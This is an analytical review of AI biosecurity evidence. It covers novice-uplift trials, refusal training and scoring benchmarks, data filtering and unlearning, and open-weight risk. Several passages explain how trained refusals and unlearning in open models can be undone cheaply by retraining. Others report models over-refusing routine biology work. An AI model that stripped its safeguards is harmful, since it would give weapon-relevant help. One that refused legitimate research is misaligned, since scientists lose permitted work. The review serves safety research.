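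The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. From simulations, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core workflow. A trial needs only about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. At the success rate they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures), which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect of that size.

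The trial can rule out larger effects, which matters because many people had predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

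The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, since four successes in 77 are far too few for a true rate of 27%. It is less clear that they were wrong about how much models help, because their two medians differ by a factor of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. Much of what surprised people was how hard laboratory work is for beginners, with or without AI.

### Progress short of success

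Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. For the core workflow as a whole, the estimated multiplier is 1.32.

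The researchers added this analysis because low success rates had weakened the registered one, so the added analysis deserves less weight. But it uses far more of the information, and a modest benefit seems more likely than no benefit.

When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group also completed 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Because the steps come in sequence, and a person who gets past an early one is also counted at the next, the 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent. A group that only started more tasks would also lead at the later steps.

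Models may help beginners most with getting started. Beginners have to find an approach and identify materials before they can do useful work, and chatbots are good at producing a first plan. Whether this help matters for misuse depends on what happens when people have more time. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in twenty, or may get stuck at the same last step as everyone else, and the trial ended too soon to show which.

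### Beginners at a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported much larger gains on work done entirely on a computer, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their participants answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models they used were from roughly the same period as Active Site's.

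Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models. This is a large effect, with accuracy nearly three and a half times as high. They summarise the result as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight test sets.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with models. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score. The comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30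 minutes per question.

The design was weaker than Active Site's in some ways. Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered all the written question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves accounts for differences in ability, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few participants found some of the published questions online.

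Models didn't help on only one test set, a virology design task, where the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of what a model could have contributed. If so, part of the uplift on the other test sets came from finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

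Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, about twice as much as novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, models alone scored 61% and assisted novices 42%. Assisted novices did better than models alone on only a few tests, most clearly Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.

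Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and they take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the participants were answering test questions, not trying to make anything, and the absence of complaints doesn't show how often a model refused.

### The Los Alamos pilot

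An earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025), recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the other two studies.

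Three of the five people who had the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who did not. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in four. Experts also stepped in when participants were stuck, which probably helped the weaker participants most and narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

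The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The later model mostly avoided such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

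Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a trial can't detect a model's help if people succeed without it. They also think researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on describing how people use the models. The Active Site trial shows the risk of the first recommendation. Hardly anyone in its control group finished, so a huge effect would have been easy to see, but a modest effect is hard to detect when both groups nearly always fail. The second recommendation goes too far. Descriptions can explain how a model helped someone, but policymakers also need to know how often it helps, and measuring that requires enough participants.

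### Why the results disagree

The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. In the computer study, participants had to submit answers, and they could often have scored well by copying out the model's. In the laboratory study, they had to produce living cells, which a model could not do for them.

The usual explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, and there is some evidence for it. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show how to carry out the steps by hand. The gap between text and lab work extends beyond beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

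But tacit knowledge doesn't explain very well which tasks people succeeded at. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. More than 80% of both groups failed to assemble DNA, even though people do an important part of that task on a screen.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that part in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND project published in November. They used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

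According to the notebooks, many people had asked for several sets of materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials and four more were using the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 41%, not the 21% that the original coding implied. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general.

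The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. A good part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill in this trial was therefore a gap in the models' knowledge, which the next release can close. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and give much better answers to badly written questions.

The users are the other part of the explanation. A beginner who can't recognise a bad answer doesn't know when to ask again. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Some participants barely used the models, but those who used them more did no better at growing cells, so more use wouldn't have been enough.

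The computer study shows signs of the same problem. When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Most tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring helps when the model is usually right, but in a laboratory, following wrong advice that sounds confident can delay work by a week.

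Medical researchers have faced the same problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models with members of the public because near-perfect scores on licensing exams don't necessarily carry over to real use. Exam questions give the relevant facts in the right words, but a patient, or a novice troubleshooting an experiment, has to decide which facts to mention.

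### What the trials leave open

No newer laboratory trial with beginners seems to have appeared, so the best evidence about hands-on uplift comes from models that are now more than a year old. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial. The reanalysis shows that models give better advice, which is the main reason to expect a larger effect today, but it doesn't show that people with that advice succeed more often.

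After seeing the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These numbers look low now. The forecasters gave them before the reanalysis came out, and they may have treated a result based on nine successes as firmer than it was. If a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

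The trial also provides little evidence about people who are skilled at using models or at biology. An experienced biologist can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual lab skills, so the same model might help her much more than it helps a beginner, or might add little to what she already knows. Anthropic's planning exercises with biologists partly address this, but every team had a model, and the participants could only guess how they would have done without one.

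Active Site's participants worked alone and couldn't ask for help, whereas a real group could divide the work and give the bench tasks to whoever was best at them. They also couldn't use their models or the internet outside sessions. In other ways the trial was easier than reality. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

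METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the Active Site trial, argues for repeating such trials about twice a year and starting to pilot trials with expert teams, which are harder to recruit and score. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for the results of such a trial.

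METR proposes releasing a model based on quicker tests, then tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. This could work for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, but not for one with open weights, because the developer can't take the weights back.

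## Trained refusals and how they are scored

Developers can train a model to refuse requests that might help someone make a weapon. This is difficult because the few dangerous requests look similar to a vast number of harmless ones that the model should still answer. Some models now refuse nearly all the dangerous questions in public tests, but they also turn away students and scientists.

### How a model learns to refuse

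Developers usually begin with a written policy, such as OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025). One of its red lines rules out using the company's models to create biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and businesses that build on the company's models can change defaults such as tone but cannot override the hard rules.

People are the main audience for this document, and it takes training, not publication, to change the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this training. Trainers take a sensitive request, attach the relevant part of the policy, and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. Another model filters out the unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the policy text and train the model on the remaining request, reasoning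 and answer. After enough examples, the model reasons as though it had been given the policy.

In the next stage, the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The scores can come from people who pick the better of two answers, from another AI model, or from a set of rules that each check an answer against one clause of the policy.

Refusal training makes a model tend to refuse requests that read a certain way. The model has only the current interaction to go on, and rarely has information about who the user is or what they will do with the answer. A professor and an impostor who type the same words will get much the same reply. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 fully answering one request but refusing a more malicious-sounding request for the same information. People can sometimes get around trained refusals.

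Training can also fail to produce the intended behavior without anyone trying to defeat it. OpenAI admits that no training process covers every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

All-or-nothing refusal suits dual-use questions badly, since a general answer is often harmless and a detailed one is not. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore switched to what it calls safe-completions. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

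*r* = *h* × *s*

When the full answer to a question would be dangerous, giving it might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the working details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the training favours it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and gave them 620 prompts related to biological risk. The models were about equally safe, and the one with the new training was more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. The company's released models differed more. Graders found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair is the better evidence.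 In that comparison, the new method reduced the helpfulness lost to safety training in biology without making the model safer.

### Why one score misleads

Imagine three chatbots that each receive 100 dangerous questions and 100 harmless ones, such as a student's question about how vaccines are made.

| Invented chatbot | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered | Difference between refusal rates |
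|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |
| B | 90 | 98 | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 |

B is the best of the three overall, but it comes second on both scores, so someone who looked at only one of them would not choose it. A does best on the dangerous questions but also refuses most of the students, and C does best on the harmless questions because it refuses almost nothing.

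The last column is Youden's J, the refusal rate on dangerous questions minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 19 models on protein-design tasks. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions because it refused more of the less risky requests and was no better at catching the riskier ones.

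A single number is convenient, but it treats helping with a dangerous request and refusing a legitimate one as equally bad. Helping one person with a pandemic virus could do more harm than refusing a great many students, and how many is a matter of judgement. It is better to publish both error rates and let readers weigh them.

### Three tiers of questions

SecureBio tests refusals with *BioTIER*, a set of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each one needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides them into three tiers. The top tier, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, and models should refuse these no matter who asks. Another 149 prompts concern dual-use research that models should discuss only with verified researchers. The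 remaining 144 are about biology that should be open to all. Some of these are plainly harmless, and others come close to a dangerous topic without asking for anything dangerous.

SecureBio calculates two scores from these tiers. The refuse score is the share of the top 398 prompts that a model declines, on the assumption that the user is an ordinary member of the public. The permit score is the share of the 144 open prompts that it answers.

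Testers put each prompt to each model ten times. If the developer's service returns a code for a blocked request, the testers count a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the reply contains the substantive content the user asked for. The three models agreed with one another about 96% of the time. An answer with warnings still counts as an answer. A reply that offers only generic information counts as a refusal, so a model can be credited with refusing when it gives a cautious overview, as OpenAI now trains its models to do.

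Among the 52 models in the original study, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models had permit scores above 98%. The main exceptions were the Claude models that refused most reliably; Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the open prompts.

A model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, but only up to a point. Grok 4.20 refused about 80% of the restricted prompts in its first test and still answered at least 95% of the open ones. Raising refusals of restricted prompts above 90% seems to have meant refusing more open prompts too, since the Claude models that managed it mostly answered between 86% and 89% of the open ones. Their mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary between the two, where specialists might also hesitate.

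The tiers also showed that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered. A model can therefore score 95% overall and still refuse almost nothing on one topic.

### Different scores on a different day

While writing up the results, the *BioTIER* team retested four models with the same prompts and grading, and three had changed. SecureBio then began testing models regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes.

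| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refuse | 46% (May) | 74% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Refuse | 67% (May) | 52% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Refuse | 80% (May) | 68% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refuse | 95% (May) | 95% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Refuse | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refuse | About 99% (29 October) | About 99% (5 November) |
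| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permit | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

The changes between May and July are unlikely to be due to chance. Each prompt was attempted ten times, so random variation should mostly average out, and Opus 4.8's score moved by only a tenth of a point.

In May, Gemini declined in its own words whenever it refused, which SecureBio calls a soft refusal. By July, nearly all its refusals were blocks by Google's service. Google most likely added a classifier or made an existing one stricter. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to how often the developers' services blocked requests.

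An outsider who tests a commercial model is therefore testing both the model and the system around it, as Okonkwo and colleagues did with Fable 5. Gemini's score of 74% doesn't show that the model itself became more likely to refuse, and it may behave exactly as it did in May.

Other tests suggest that this problem is common. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that OpenAI's service blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's legitimate research tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by the Anthropic models they tested had the same reason code, which they took as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates rather than from reasoning about each case. The refusal rates quoted for models may mostly describe their classifiers.

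The repeat tests also show how quickly a refusal score can go out of date. Of the 144 open prompts, Opus 5.5 answered about 54 on 29 October and about 82 a week later, so a scientist who gave up on it in October might have found it useful in November. Grok 4.7's protection weakened after its October test, so anyone still relying on that score would have overestimated its safeguards. System cards report how safeguards performed at or just before release. Refusal scores should therefore be dated, and rankings of models tested in different months should be treated with some caution.

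The change to Opus 5.5 was probably an improvement for most users, and it fits Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives. But looser classifiers might also let through more disguised requests without lowering the refuse score, because that score covers only direct questions, nearly all of which the system already blocked.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

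In July, SecureBio described over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model should answer, as a problem in a minority of models. That now seems to understate the problem, because later results showed that Opus 5.5, one of the leading models, refused most of the open prompts for at least a short time.

Opus 5.5's score of 37.3% suggests that it refused some ordinary biology questions as well as those near the boundary. Questions near the boundary make up 10 of the open tier's 24 themes. If the prompts are spread evenly across themes, a model that refused all of these questions and answered everything else would score about 58%. Opus 5.5's November score is about what refusals near the boundary alone would produce. The themes may differ in size, so this is only a rough check.

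Models do worse on real research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* has 61 routine tasks that specialists adapted from published studies, most with data files attached, and 46 that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. Nearly every combination of model and software refused the routine tasks at a higher rate than the hazardous ones.

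The researchers attribute this to the systems reacting to alarming words, which are common in published virology and which the hazardous tasks avoided. They also cite a correlation of 0.91 between how much of one set a system refused and how much of the other. That adds little support, since a generally strict system would refuse more of both. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is much stronger evidence.

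The differences between the two benchmarks' prompts help explain the gap in their results. *BioTIER*'s open prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while the routine tasks in the second benchmark are everyday work for a biologist. Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers behind the second benchmark, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration" when he uses leading models for bioengineering. He is one person with an interest in the subject, but the figures for routine tasks make his complaint believable.

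Refusals are more disruptive when a model works through a long task on its own, because a single refusal can stop the whole task. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each step, and the steps are independent, a 30-step analysis has a 45% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98³⁰). The scientist would then lose almost half her runs, even though a permit score of 98% would look excellent.

### Who draws the line

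Both scores depend on each prompt being in the right tier. SecureBio developed the tiers with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several of these organisations work on preventing catastrophes, so they are well qualified to identify dangerous knowledge, but they might also judge a prompt dangerous more readily than a working virologist would. The prompt writers did include virologists and microbiologists. Requiring consensus removes prompts that the reviewers disagreed about, but it can't correct an assumption they all share.

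Competent people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues put requests to design proteins that attach to a toxin in their riskiest tier, and a model's J rises when it refuses requests in that tier. *BioSecBench-Refusal* classes a similar task as legitimate, because researchers design such proteins when they look for antivenoms. Refusing these requests could therefore raise a model's score on the first test and lower it on the second.

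The tests can also give conflicting results for a model as a whole. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of prompts in *RefusalBench*, more than any other model there, but fewer than 30% of the restricted prompts in *BioTIER*. One test consists of protein-design tasks and the other covers far more of biology, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. A buyer who saw only one of the results would get the wrong idea of the model.

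The refuse score is also hard to interpret because it combines two tiers that SecureBio wants developers to treat differently. A service for verified researchers that followed the recommendations exactly would refuse all 249 prompts in the top tier and answer all 149 in the middle one. Its refuse score would be 249 out of 398, or 63%, which looks mediocre. For such a service, the score for each tier is much more informative than the total.

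*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish results for each major version of a product rather than once per model, use shared benchmarks, and report how often they block harmless prompts. These changes would be useful even if nobody agreed on the exact tiers, because readers could at least see which line each developer had chosen.

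### What a single question leaves out

Each *BioTIER* test is a single question in English, with no follow-up and no tools, so it can't capture the long exchanges that real misuse would probably involve. A high refuse score shows that a system recognises a dangerous question when somebody asks it openly. The score is useful because a system that fails this test is unlikely to do better against a careful attacker, but it probably overstates how well the system would resist one.

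The benchmark also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. An old, weak model that confidently gives wrong answers gets the same mark as a current one that gives accurate advice. The low refusal scores of older models are therefore less worrying than they look, but the same score would be a serious problem in a model that beats virologists at troubleshooting. SecureBio plans to start grading the answers and to add longer conversations, other languages, and chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

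Developers could also train a model to do well on the test without making it safer in general. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations and gives them only summary results, so that they can't pick out individual prompts. It also holds back some *BioTIER* prompts, and testing a model on these could reveal whether it does suspiciously well on the rest. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, though the researchers say no funder had a role in the tiers, the prompts or the analysis.

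## Removing dangerous knowledge, and the case of open weights

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or remove it by unlearning, instead of training the model to withhold it. This matters most for models with open weights, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals.

### How data filtering works

The published filtering methods follow roughly the same steps. Software screens the training data and flags documents that seem to contain hazardous knowledge. The developer removes them and trains a model on the rest. Testers then check whether the model has less knowledge of the hazardous subject and still performs as well on everything else. Researchers usually also train a matching model on unfiltered data to see what the filter changed.

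A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so screening has to use little computing power per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) began with a simple word search for terms common in papers on risky biology. About 92% of documents passed, so a small classifier only had to check the rest and put back the harmless ones. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

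The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage, using the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, because it rated nearly half of the documents caught by the word search as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%, so the team made stricter versions. On one that scores each answer separately, so that a model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

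Anthropic tried filtering information about all CBRN weapons out of pretraining data, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that a filtered model scored 30.8% on hazardous questions and an unfiltered one 33.7%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The calculation is fair, but because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, the result doesn't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model with much more hazardous knowledge.

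Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on every document, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect the AI-written documents they had used to grade the classifiers were too unlike real ones.

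A filter can also remove parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing whole documents with removing only their medical words and phrases. In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents reduced medical knowledge to about that of a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing only words and phrases reduced it to that of a model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger than these.

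### Information that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well.

O'Brien and colleagues think this adds little risk where the information is easy to find, because a person who can search for it doesn't need the model. This argument is only partly convincing, because the trials with beginners showed that people often struggle to choose among sources and apply what they read, and a model that reads well could help with both. However, the test gave each model exactly the right abstract, which someone who doesn't know the field might not find.

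### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning suppresses knowledge in a finished model. It takes much less computation than training a new model on filtered data, and a developer can do it after discovering a problem. But a little retraining often brings the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

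The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles taught them nothing hazardous, but it quickly defeated a suppression method called circuit breaking. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove this kind of protection by accident.

Withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining offers limited protection, because a run of that length takes little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good material to retrain on, which could cost tens of thousands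 of dollars and take real expertise. For comparison, the harmless WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where that obstacle hardly exists. They trained models on protein sequences with all viral proteins left out, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. They then retrained the models on the missing sequences, most of which are public. This undid the effect of filtering for less than $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

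The advantage of removing training text over unlearning also varies a good deal between studies. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed 13 times as much retraining text to recover from the removal of words and phrases as from unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to recover from the removal of whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, but found a more than tenfold advantage over the methods they compared it with. The two teams used different subjects and unlearning methods, and it is unclear which difference matters.

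It is also uncertain how durable filtering would be in a very large model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite. The language models in these studies had at most 7 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

Circuit breaking, a form of suppression, made models worse at using hazardous text they had just been given. Filtering can't do this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The combination failed when they retrained a model and also gave it the text. They also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

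### What remains after the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or user vetting, and they can easily remove its trained refusals. When OpenAI tried this on its open model, gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and the model stayed about as capable. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in its post on the study that suppressing knowledge in these ways is plausible only when people have to use the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

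The remaining limit is what the model can't do, either because the developer filtered its training data or because the model isn't good enough. Retraining can narrow both gaps, and anyone who restores the missing knowledge can publish the altered model for others to use. People have already retrained many open models to remove refusals and published the "uncensored" versions. The work of undoing a filter is therefore a barrier to the first person who does it, but perhaps not to anyone else.

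### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing an open model only as its developer releases it misses what other people could turn it into. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

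OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes biological tests of whether an attacker could alter the model to reach the company's High capability level. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach it. The altered model generally did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

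The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of their tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. In SecureBio's outside tests, the altered version scored an average of 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and released the model.

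This is a much better way to assess an open model than counting its refusals, and other developers could copy it. But the first answer depends on whether o3 was really below High, and critics had argued that OpenAI never showed this for the closely related o3-pro. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might get further with better tools, or by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

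The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last open one, each can truthfully say it added little, but together they can still pass a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should consider total risk as well as added risk.

The gpt-oss work also included an accidental test of mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology data sets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut had no substantial effect. This is consistent with the results from stricter filters, because a model trained on half the papers on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common.

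### How far open models are behind

The best open model is about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177.

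Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

None of these figures measures ability in biology. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, and Anthropic treats it as having crossed CB-1 and releases it only with strong restrictions on biology. Ergo matches the general score of Fable 5, a model that Anthropic said could give a malicious actor significant uplift. If these open models are as good at biology as they are in general, anyone can now download roughly the abilities that Anthropic considers too risky to offer without classifiers.

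Current open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be that good at biology. K3.1 Pro's launch post emphasises coding, 3D design and financial research, and a model can improve a lot in those areas without learning any virology. The comparison by Wallace and colleagues included an earlier Kimi model, K2, but K2 dates from mid-2025, so its results can't settle how capable K3.1 Pro is. Policymakers would learn far more from a biological version of OpenAI's worst-case test on K3.1 Pro than from another general ranking.

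Developers also vary in how much they disclose about safeguards. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This shows that a leading open developer is willing to give up some capability for safety, though in cybersecurity rather than biology. Moonshot's earlier K2.6 answered most of the restricted prompts in *BioTIER*.

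Readers can't learn much from a developer's statement that it filters its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The filters can also target something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future work.

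### The cost to science

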